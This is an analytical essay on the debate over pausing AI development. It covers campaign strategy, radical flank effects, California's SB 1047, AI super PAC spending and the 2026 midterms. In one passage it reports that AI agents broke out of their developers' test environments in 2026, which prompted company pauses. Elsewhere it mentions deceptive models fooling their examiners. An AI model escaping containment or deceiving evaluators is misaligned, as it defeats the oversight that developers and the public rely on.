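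He overstated the evidence when he wrote that the United States had not had a major nuclear accident since it created its nuclear regulator in 1975. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. Even a very strict regulator can miss something. If deceptive models can fool their examiners, as Bensinger's side fears, a strict agency could delay AI for years and then approve a deceptive model.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and former head of Open Philanthropy, published "We're Not Ready" at the end of October. He would have paused AI worldwide if he could, but he was less sure that a partial pause would help. As a compromise, he supported responsible scaling policies, in which a company says in advance which dangerous abilities would require it to stop and what protections it would need before continuing. People who disagree about the risk can accept such a policy because the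 company keeps working as long as its models are harmless. The weakness is that the company sets the conditions itself and decides whether it has met them.

Elmore thought people who drew these distinctions were conceding too much. She told Alexander that she and PauseAI mostly wanted a long pause, during which researchers might solve alignment or governments might write effective rules. If alignment proved impossible, people would at least stay alive. None of the plans for a short, well-timed pause addresses the possibility that alignment is impossible. *Deconfusing Pauses* later separated the two aims more clearly. A moratorium is meant to prevent AGI for a long time and would need unprecedented international cooperation, while slowing AI gains time and can begin with ordinary national rules.

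Looking back on the debate, Manheim was surprised by how often opponents of a pause had attacked policies its supporters did not want. Barnett had convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not that governments would keep a policy everyone agreed was pointless. Belrose had convinced him that people disagreed mostly about what would happen and very little about what they valued. He found this encouraging because evidence about AI would keep arriving.

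### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, after AI agents had broken out of the environments in which their developers were testing them. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic said it had halted some outside security tests and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause on work that gave its most capable models access to tools. It said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

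These events are evidence against any assumption made in 2023 that leading companies would never stop voluntarily. They somewhat resemble surgical pauses, since each company stopped to study and contain a system it already had. But each company chose when to stop and what conditions to set for resuming, and an accident prompted the decision rather than a threshold set in advance. The events also provide little evidence about the overhang, because at Belrose's rate chips improve by only about 1 percent in two weeks.

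The incidents partly support Belrose's argument, because researchers learned how capable agents misbehave by watching them, which they could not have done if development had paused at the level of GPT-4. But a pause would also have prevented the incidents. They also weaken her view of how well alignment was going, since one would not expect models to break out of their tests if she were right. She could fairly reply that developers noticed the failures and corrected them before anything irreversible happened.

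The people building AI have also become more willing to ask for limits. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted the government to slow the automation of AI research. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay that called for the industry to pace itself and proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among developers on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which a company can accept without falling behind its rivals. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would do the same, while Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

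Belrose and Manheim agreed in 2023 that one developer stopping alone would achieve little, and the companies' behaviour fits this. They have been more willing to pause their own work for a few weeks after an accident than to accept a lasting limit that competitors might not share. International cooperation has only begun, and very modestly. After a summit in September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI. The channel does not limit training runs, but it is the kind of early step that Manheim thought should come before a moratorium.

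## Do strong demands help or hurt moderate ones?

Manheim wanted governments to begin with modest steps and reach a moratorium later. A campaigner who agrees with that order still has to decide what to ask for in public now. Asking for the moratorium might make the modest steps easier to win, or it might scare off politicians who would otherwise have taken them. In the formula for a campaign's value, *S* covers these effects, which could easily matter more than the small chance of winning the moratorium.

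### Four models of influence

The Overton window is the range of policies that people can propose without seeming unreasonable. In this model, a radical proposal widens that range. After Yudkowsky called in *Time* for a worldwide halt, a senator who suggests licensing is no longer taking the most extreme position.

Sociologists call a radical wing's influence on support for the moderate wing a radical flank effect, and it can help or harm the moderates. In the contrast model, radicals make their moderate allies look sensible. An official who has just passed a crowd demanding the closure of every AI laboratory may find a group that wants audits reasonable by comparison, even if the official takes the idea of a halt no more seriously than before. In the discredit model, the official sees the two groups as one movement, so the group that wants audits gets the crowd's reputation.

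In the rival ratchet strategy, advocates ask for a small rule, win it, and then ask for the next one. A duty to report on frontier models, for example, creates an office with staff and legal powers, and a later government can expand that office more easily than it could set one up.

| Model | What a loud demand for a pause does to an audit bill | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Window | Makes oversight of AI sound ordinary | Politicians discuss ideas they used to avoid |
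| Contrast | Makes the bill's supporters look sensible | Moderate groups gain support while radical ones stay unpopular |
| Discredit | Makes the bill's supporters look like extremists | Opponents cite the pause when they attack the bill |
| Ratchet | Little, or distracts from it | Small laws survive and governments extend them |

All four could be true at once, because different politicians may react differently to the same demand.

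### Small wins or large requests

In 2024 Trevor Levin argued that people working on AI policy relied too heavily on the Overton window model. He thought the metaphor made it easy to forget that an outlandish proposal can narrow the range of acceptable ideas, because a physical window rarely shuts when somebody tries to open it. Policymakers have little time for any one subject and quickly judge proposals by who seems credible. Levin thought the most effective people in Washington mostly look for small wins that are good in themselves and bring their ideal policy closer. His example was the farm lobby, which quietly makes friends with everybody and collects tens of billions of dollars in subsidies every year. He knew of little systematic evidence for either side and asked for more.

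A commenter with long experience in Washington disagreed. Congress now passes few bills, and those it does pass tend to be either transformative laws or huge must-pass packages. The commenter took this as a reason to make big requests, but it is also partly a reason to make small requests, since the packages include many minor proposals.

Another commenter thought the boldest public moves on AI had done a lot of good, including the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and even Yudkowsky's article. This commenter had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings, and none had mentioned radical ideas. The closest complaint was about visitors who don't understand why their idea can't get through the system quickly. These answers are useful, but they may miss policymakers who find an idea absurd and decline the meeting.

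Levin agreed about the extinction statement but not about the article. The statement describes a danger, whereas the article calls for drastic government action against it. He regularly heard people mention "bombing datacenters" as an extreme AI policy. Sometimes this seemed to make a milder idea look reasonable, but people often used it as evidence that those who fear AI are crazy or don't understand politics. He wasn't sure whether the pause letter had helped.

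Levin accepted that without enough time to build on small wins, a 2 percent chance of getting a policy that works would be a better bet than the ratchet. But he thought that even five years would favour the ratchet. Suppose that a full licensing system takes three steps, and that each has a 50 percent chance once the previous one has succeeded. The chance of completing all three is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, which is much better than 2 percent. But if dangerous AI arrives after the second step, the full system won't be ready in time, although the two smaller rules may still help.

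His main example was the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order. Trump easily reversed it, but the transparency laws in California and New York may last longer because statutes are more durable than executive orders. California's law fits the contrast model about as well as the ratchet model, since it passed after the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047.

Amodei describes Anthropic's approach in terms close to Levin's. He writes that because most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary technology, many safety advocates focused on measures that kept options open, prepared for a fast reaction later, or gave the world better information.

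### Asking for proof of safety

Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, recommends a different sort of moderation, in how a demand sounds more than in how strict it is. He observes that Britain's most effective anti-housebuilding organisation calls itself the Campaign to Protect Rural England, not Pause Housebuilding. In the 1940s it helped shape a planning system that grants permission infrequently and often with onerous conditions.

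Clare suggests that AI campaigners ask for something similar. Companies would have to prove to the equivalent of a planning officer that their models are safe, submit to independent audits, assess economic and environmental effects, and compensate people whose livelihoods automation disrupts. If no company could meet these conditions, development would stop even though nobody had demanded a halt. He thinks these demands are also closer to what most worried people want, since many would be delighted to have safe advanced AI.

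A rule like this could be as restrictive as a pause, and Barnett feared that such rules were one way an indefinite pause might come about. Clare suggests a strong demand that sounds mild, so his advice doesn't settle whether strong demands help mild ones. It suits campaigners who would accept proof of safety, but those who want a halt whatever the tests show would be hiding their real aim, and opponents can work out that an impossible condition would amount to a halt.

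Leaving out the real aim can also produce the wrong policy. A writer on LessWrong argued that advocacy for AI rules may do net harm if it doesn't explain the risk of extinction. A government that hears only that AI is powerful and dangerous will treat it like a gun that also produces money. It will try to keep AI from terrorists and rivals while investing heavily in better versions, and it will have no reason to stop its own companies. Congressional support for keeping advanced chips from China partly fits this pattern.

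A commenter replied that even imperfect rules are a good start, because they establish AI as an industry that needs oversight. In the commenter's example, there is an 80 percent chance that AI improves gradually and a 20 percent chance that it improves very fast. A modest strategy that works half the time in the gradual case and never in the fast one succeeds 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent of the time. A drastic strategy with a 5 percent chance of success in either case is much worse. But the commenter also wanted campaigners to mention extinction early, so that people would respond more coherently if an alarming accident happened. This is a reason to combine frank warnings with modest requests, which fits Levin's distinction between the statement and the article.

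### The case for plain speaking

Some campaigners think caution has been a mistake from the start. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour criticised reasoning they had heard from many people who would have liked AGI development to stop. These people thought a halt was infeasible and expected that endorsing one would make them less credible when they argued for feasible policies. They therefore chose their words tactically, though they avoided outright lies.

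Soares (2025) argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that this caution defeats itself, because listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief and treat the belief as shameful. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

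His other evidence comes from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials declined to comment. No member of Congress who had praised the book privately was yet willing to do so in public. That suggests politicians were ready to hear about extinction but still thought it risky to agree publicly.

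Soares disagreed with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047 and thought the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought a bill that required annual reports seemed insincere coming from people who expected everyone to die. He acknowledged that the veto fits both explanations. His friend later found the book's endorsements surprising, but pointed out that a blunt message that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

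Another possible explanation for politicians' new openness is that AI models became more capable. One commenter attributed the change almost entirely to this. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that blunt briefings since then had contributed. Both influences increased over the same period, so the timing does little to separate their effects.

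Soares uses "courage" to mean stating the real concern, which a person can do politely. A commenter warned that people find it annoying when a speaker treats a contentious claim as obvious. Another thought that many listeners have learned to ignore anyone who asks them to worry about a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Soares replied that people who think the danger is substantial should stop describing it as tiny.

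Speaking plainly doesn't always lead to a strong demand. A commenter, reasoning as someone with a p(doom) of 25 percent, said they couldn't honestly just call for a stop, because a coalition that wanted one might make many possible futures much worse. They compared this to Iranian leftists who confidently called for an end to the Shah's rule, when a great deal depended on how it ended.

### Counting lawmakers

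The campaign group ControlAI has tested plain speaking on a larger scale. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) says policy experts had warned the group that it could not talk to politicians about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. He describes influence as getting attention, giving information, persuading and then prompting action, and considers persuasion the easiest step because lawmakers already care about staying alive. He says most of the lawmakers he meets have never heard of the risk. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign. The group also credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026.

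García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that just over a third of the first 70 or so lawmakers she briefed for ControlAI sat in the House of Commons. About as many sat in the Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. A reader of Alfour's essay counted about 35 MPs, or 5 percent of the Commons, among the 112 supporters. The reader looked up five of these MPs and found that only one had spoken about the dangers of superintelligence. A separate parliamentary motion critical of AI had attracted 33 MPs, so 35 signatures may not be very hard to get.

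Alfour answered that the signatures were meant only to show that the experts had been wrong about what politicians would listen to, and they do show that. To support his stronger claim, that frank briefings work better than the quieter methods he criticises, he would need to compare their results with what those methods achieved for the same effort. Another commenter distinguished signing a vague statement, for which information may be enough, from passing a law that prevents companies from making a lot of money, which requires real persuasion. Alfour said he aims for a sequence of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. This is a kind of ratchet, except that ControlAI announces its final goal at the beginning.

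ControlAI has since taken the same message to the United States, where it says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 on the need to prohibit superintelligence globally. That total combines members and staff.

### Predictions of impossibility

In *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026), Elmore argues that people forget how unthinkable a successful idea once seemed. When she began organising PauseAI US, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was nearly impossible. She gives four examples to show how wrong they were.

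1. They said voters would not care enough about AI. By June 2026, she writes, Americans ranked its dangers above abortion and guns.

2. They said extinction was too strange a subject for mainstream politics. Mitt Romney, a former senator and presidential candidate, had just called it the country's most urgent priority.

3. They treated progress in AI as unstoppable. The White House had just used export controls to shut off almost all access to Anthropic's Claude Fable, which she calls a partial pause.

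4. They thought it wrong to hold AI back. A former White House adviser who had wanted to let companies "cook" had just endorsed an article saying that development should stop at once if the companies' own warnings were true.

Elmore's examples are good evidence against the claim that politicians would never discuss these things, but weaker evidence about a pause. Blocking access to a finished model doesn't stop anyone from training the next one, and someone who doubts the companies' warnings can easily agree that development should stop if those warnings are true. Elmore herself says that an international treaty is still a long way off.

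She compares the pause to gay marriage, which most of the adults around her opposed in 2000. But people remember the radical causes that won and forget many of those that lost. To estimate how often an unthinkable demand becomes law, we would have to count the failures too.

### Leicht's objections

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has criticised both radical demands and some of the small wins that moderates pursue. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht (2025) argued that the methods AI safety advocates used in 2023 had stopped working. In 2023, he wrote, politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it and add a warning. By February 2025 many thought they understood it, and their aides could quickly look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Safety rules polled well but won few votes. They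 were associated with the Democrats closely enough to annoy Republicans, but the Democrats had not made them a priority.

Leicht also warned against "poisoned wins". If a broad state law drove three start-ups away, opponents would use it as an example in the next, more important fight. An alliance with environmentalists against data centres might do similar damage. This is a problem for the ratchet model, because a small law can be hard to reverse and still make the next one harder to pass. But Leicht doesn't think every small win is poisoned. A year later he recommended transparency duties and whistleblower protections at every level of government, including the states.

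In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, from September 2025, Leicht argued that a mass movement needs simple, stable demands, but experts keep changing their minds about which AI rules would help. If campaigners had built a movement in 2023 around a pause at GPT-4's level, it would already have been asking for something unworkable. People with stronger feelings about jobs, the environment or large companies could also take it over. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* similarly found little to unite striking screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and researchers who write about the singularity.

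Leicht was especially worried about appearances. He thinks the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state AI laws partly because senators believed the public's anger was genuine. Politicians don't much care about the votes of 5,000 activists but may treat the activists as a sign of a wider public mood. If politicians learn that donors paid to organise the activists, they have less reason to read them that way, and may start to doubt the public concern that already existed. He would prefer narrow groups that speak credibly for particular people, such as Encode.

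Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), applied the argument to a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on building data centres. He argued that a radical flank helps only if there are moderates who share its goal but want gentler means, and he couldn't find any. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the bill within hours as "idiocy" and "China First". He expected condemning the pause to become an easy way for politicians to show they weren't against technology. He added that a diluted climate law still cuts emissions, whereas a diluted pause that bound only the United States might send AI development to less democratic countries.

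By September 2026, senior senators from both parties had been working on a draft AI law, which made his claim about the missing moderates harder to defend than it had been in March. Their work is only slight evidence for the contrast model, because the Hugging Face break-in could explain their interest even if Sanders had no influence on them.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply by a supporter of a pause, argued that Leicht assumed politics would stay much the same even though concern about AI was growing quickly. It said that an anti-AI movement was coming anyway, and that people worried about extinction should join and try to steer it. It also found it odd to fear that these people would be strong enough to cause a bad pause but too weak to improve it. Leicht agreed that the movement would happen, but he feared that people worried about extinction would damage their own reputation, which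 takes far less influence than changing what a large coalition demands.

### What experiments can settle

The best evidence on radical flanks comes from other movements. In 2022, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg reported two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with almost 2,800 participants altogether. Participants read about a moderate group, which stayed the same, and a more radical group, whose tactics and aims varied. Radical tactics such as damaging property increased support for the moderates by making them seem less radical in comparison, but radical aims did not have this effect.

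Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same British adults before and after a week of disruptive protests by the climate group Just Stop Oil. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The researchers could not randomly assign who heard about the protests, so this link is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments provide.

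These studies support pause campaigners less than they first appear to. PauseAI and ControlAI are radical mainly in their aims, and aims made no difference in the experiments. The studies also don't show that disruptive tactics would be safe for AI groups, because property damage might improve the public's view of moderates while provoking legislators. The worst recent act was far outside anything these groups organise. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in April 2026, and the man arrested for it had written online about existential risk from AI. Opponents can use such an attack to discredit the cause, including people who had nothing to do with the attack.

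Contrast also requires an audience that can tell the groups apart. Leicht thinks this is unlikely in AI safety, where radicals and moderates may share donors. Suppose a demand for a pause makes legislators who see two separate groups 10 percentage points more likely to support an audit bill, and those who see a single movement 20 points less likely. The demand then helps the bill only if more than two-thirds of legislators see two groups. If the drop were 5 points instead of 20, just over a third would be enough.

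Researchers have also begun to test messages about AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* describes experiments in several countries with competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. The messages shifted people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less willing to take political action. They also reduced support for the most extreme petitions. A campaign about AI's economic effects could therefore persuade people but discourage activism, though warnings of extinction might work differently.

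In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults to measure how willing people were to act on different harms from AI. The EA Forum essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the trial in questioning whether campaigners should open with catastrophe. Even if another harm makes the public more willing to act, the resulting action might not support rules against catastrophe, since anger about lost jobs, for example, could produce a law on redundancy pay.

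Public opinion is also a poor guide to what legislators will do. The same EA Forum essay reports that 89 percent of British people want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, while the government's AI bill has stalled. A message that raised this figure to 95 percent would probably change little in Parliament, while one that persuaded a few ministers might change a lot but would hardly show up in public surveys.

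## The political reaction to campaigns for AI regulation

Surveys and experiments can only suggest how politicians will respond to a campaign for AI rules, but several real campaigns have now ended. The first large one was for SB 1047, a California bill. Within two years of its defeat, technology investors had set up a fund to oppose candidates who favoured such laws, and the White House was attacking effective altruism by name. The campaigners may have provoked this reaction, though the order of events does not prove it.

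### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its official sponsors, the outside groups that campaigned for it, were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, Encode, and an affiliate of the Economic Security Project, which works on incomes and monopoly.

The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million, and modified versions that cost more than $10 million to make. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. It would have required developers to do five main things.

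1. Protect the model from theft, and be able to shut it down completely, before training began.

2. Write a safety plan, publish a version of it, and follow it.

3. Test whether the model could cause critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent it.

4. Hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

5. Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

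The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers and allowed the attorney general to sue developers that broke the rules. For the most serious violations, the maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for repeat violations.

Wiener called the bill light because it exempted almost every AI company and required no licence. Developers would have judged for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release, and the largest had already publicly promised to do much of the testing. In August he lightened the bill further by dropping a proposed new agency, replacing a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", and limiting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and Amodei then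 wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk also supported it.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Many critics worried about its effect on models that anyone can download. A developer can't recall the copies or control how people modify them, but it might have been held liable for the results. The bill's standard of reasonable care was also vague, and a company might learn only from a judge whether it had done enough. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules.

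SB 1047 was partly a heavy rule by the definition used here, because it forbade the release of a model that was too dangerous. But officials could not have refused permission in advance, and would have had to go to court if they disagreed with a developer's judgement. Companies could see the bill as paperwork or as a possible ban, depending on whether they expected reasonable officials or lawsuits.

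Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he said the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system would be used in a risky setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI could do, but agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

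Some of these reasons would support a broader law rather than a lighter one, since a bill that covered small, specialised models would have applied to many more companies. Newsom also mentioned in the message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so supporters had some grounds to suspect that lobbying mattered more than the threshold.

### Hardened opponents or a first draft

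Soares, who had wanted a bill openly aimed at preventing human extinction, tentatively suggested that SB 1047 did some harm. He thought it may have turned the Republicans Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance against what they saw as an attempt to regulate a young technology industry, and led prominent Democrats such as Newsom and Pelosi to settle on opposing strong rules. A critic replied that the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, and that a stricter version would have been easier to attack.

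Vance was sceptical of AI regulation before the veto of SB 1047. The AI Safety Newsletter described him that way in July 2024, when Trump chose him as his running mate. He had recently told a Senate hearing that large technology companies were overstating AI's risks to justify rules that would stifle competition, and he made much the same argument as vice president at an international summit in Paris in February 2025. Wiener had introduced SB 1047 five months before Trump chose Vance, so the bill could have influenced Vance's views. But Vance was criticising big companies that asked for regulation, and most of the big companies were lobbying against the bill.

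Cruz became a leading opponent of state AI laws, and in 2025 he promoted a ten-year ban on them that the Senate rejected. His opposition may not have been a reaction to California's SB 1047, since a senator who wants a single national policy would also have had reason to oppose Colorado's AI Act, which was mainly about discrimination. If SB 1047 did turn him against AI safety, the effect apparently did not last beyond the first serious accident. By September 2026 he was helping to draft the federal bill that might let officials block a model's release.

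A competing interpretation is that SB 1047 was a first draft of later laws. After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency, and Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to match. SB 53 kept SB 1047's published safety plan, incident reports and protection for employees, but dropped the shutdown requirement, the annual audit and the duty to hold back a dangerous model.

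This is an unusually direct connection between a failed bill and a successful one, but it doesn't show that the failed bill was necessary. A campaign for transparency alone might have succeeded in 2024 and saved a year.

The two readings are compatible, because a campaign can help in one legislature and hurt in another. Suppose the SB 1047 campaign raised the chance of a state transparency law worth 1 unit from 30 to 60 percent, but lowered the chance of a federal law worth 10 units from 20 to 15 percent. It would have gained 0.3 expected units in California and lost 0.5 in Washington. If the federal chance fell by only 2 points, the campaign would have had a net gain of 0.1. A shift in Congress too small to measure in practice could therefore decide whether the campaign was worthwhile.

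### Two networks of donors

Andreessen Horowitz, one of the firms that fought SB 1047, later helped to organise the industry's election spending through Leading the Future. This group is a super PAC, an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it discloses its donors and doesn't coordinate with candidates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported its launch in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. The group supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

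Three donors account for most of the money. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reported from federal filings that the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million.

Leading the Future copied a method that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry. That industry's super PAC, Fairshake, and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Fairshake spent $10 million attacking one critic of the industry in a California primary and $40 million helping to defeat another in Ohio. It advertised on whatever issues local voters cared about, and Leading the Future takes the same approach,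 hardly mentioning AI in its advertisements. In New York it attacked Alex Bores, who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, for having once worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts, even though one of Palantir's founders was among the group's donors.

Public First, the rival network, supports stricter rules and has two former members of Congress as its leaders, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Carson told the Los Angeles Times that Leading the Future had been the "forcing function" for creating it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic pledged $20 million, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million.

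Public First has also attracted criticism for its secrecy. Its central body, Public First Action, is a type of non-profit that does not have to name its donors, and it passes money to super PACs, which must name theirs. Anthropic gave its $20 million on condition that it not be used to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that at least $5.5 million that Public First Action passed to the super PACs must therefore have come from other people, whose names the public can't learn. Six donors who gave directly to the super PACs are known, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, a researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000.

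The criticism is embarrassing for a network that lists transparency as its top AI policy issue. Anthropic's condition may also matter less than it seems, because when a gift pays for a non-profit's research and issue campaigns, the non-profit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Leading the Future names its donors, but it also funds Build American AI, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its own.

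### How much did they spend?

Published totals for the 2026 elections range from about $50 million to well over $100 million, mainly because they include different things. The largest comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report that combines an estimate for one network with the other network's own figure.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
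|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on the primaries, from federal filings | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White | Sataua |
| About $117 million | At least $54 million by Leading the Future, plus more than $63 million by Public First's own count | NDTV Profit |

By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and Public First $1.1 million, which brought the two networks' total to $59.2 million. Spending by other groups and in the last week of the campaign could explain most of the gap between that total and $79 million.

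The largest total, $117 million, includes some spending outside congressional races, such as more than $2 million Leading the Future spent supporting Florida's new governor. Much of the rest is probably issue advertising and running costs, which a tracker of congressional races would leave out. The $79 million is therefore the best figure for spending on those races, and the $117 million is a rougher measure of the whole effort.

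Announced fundraising totals may overstate the money received. Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million in its filing, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). The larger figure covers the whole network and may include pledges. Brockman withdrew from a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

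### Winners and losers in 2026

The networks spent more on a Democratic primary in Manhattan than on any other race. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Bores, the legislator the industry wanted to punish, lost, but the industry didn't win the seat for its own policy, and it isn't clear that its money caused his defeat. With 85 percent of the votes counted, Lasher led Bores by 39.1 percent to 35. Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and a group that spent $10 million on his behalf. Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, according to Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin, quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Calvin is not a neutral source, but several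 observers also thought the attacks had made Bores better known.

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported won in November, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future had a higher win rate, with 41 winners out of 48 and two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the count.

The comparison is almost meaningless, because Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats. For example, if it had backed 40 candidates who each had a 98 percent chance of winning and eight who each had a 25 percent chance, it could have expected 39.2 + 2 = 41.2 winners even if its money changed nothing.

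Contested races are more informative. The table lists some of them, drawn from Sataua, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) and *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation). Building the Future is a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, and Guardrails Alliance is a newer group that favours regulation.

| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
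| North Carolina House primary, March | Public First, over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and Building the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) won |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future, about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First, $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
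| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican); Guardrails Alliance, over $1 million against him | Sam Forstag (Democrat) won |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, over $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Don Davis (Democrat) won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts beat an independent |

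In every contest covered here between a Democrat and a Republican, the Democrat won, regardless of which candidate the AI money supported. In Florida, the candidate backed by the industry beat the one backed by the group that wants regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites Fortune's finding that most Republicans supported by either network lost.

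Graham's defeat is the strongest evidence that AI, as an issue, affected the midterms. Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, and Andrews won the state by more than four points after calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* adds that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Musk spent more than $445 million and the cryptocurrency industry $166 million, and they also achieved little. Because Republicans lost nearly everywhere, the results are weak evidence about any single reason for voting against them.

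The money may have more effect on politicians who are never targeted. Some may decide not to write a bill, which election results wouldn't show. Doug Calidas, who works for a group that favours AI safety rules, said in February that members of both parties were afraid Leading the Future would repeat Fairshake's success.

That fear probably weakened during the year. After the Bores race, Leading the Future avoided most contested seats. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In October even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The industry's spending hasn't won it much loyalty either. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails", and Florida's new governor endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. But a super PAC that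 wants no new law needs only a few well-placed allies, because stopping a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one.

### Attacks on effective altruism

Some of the sharpest criticism came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and blamed it for the rush of state AI laws. According to Khaleej Times, he has also argued that organisations tied to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher rules.

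Trump administration officials joined the criticism of effective altruism in mid-September 2026, a few days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort by the administration to cast effective altruists as the enemy. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, a senior defence official, calling the movement's ideology "dangerous".

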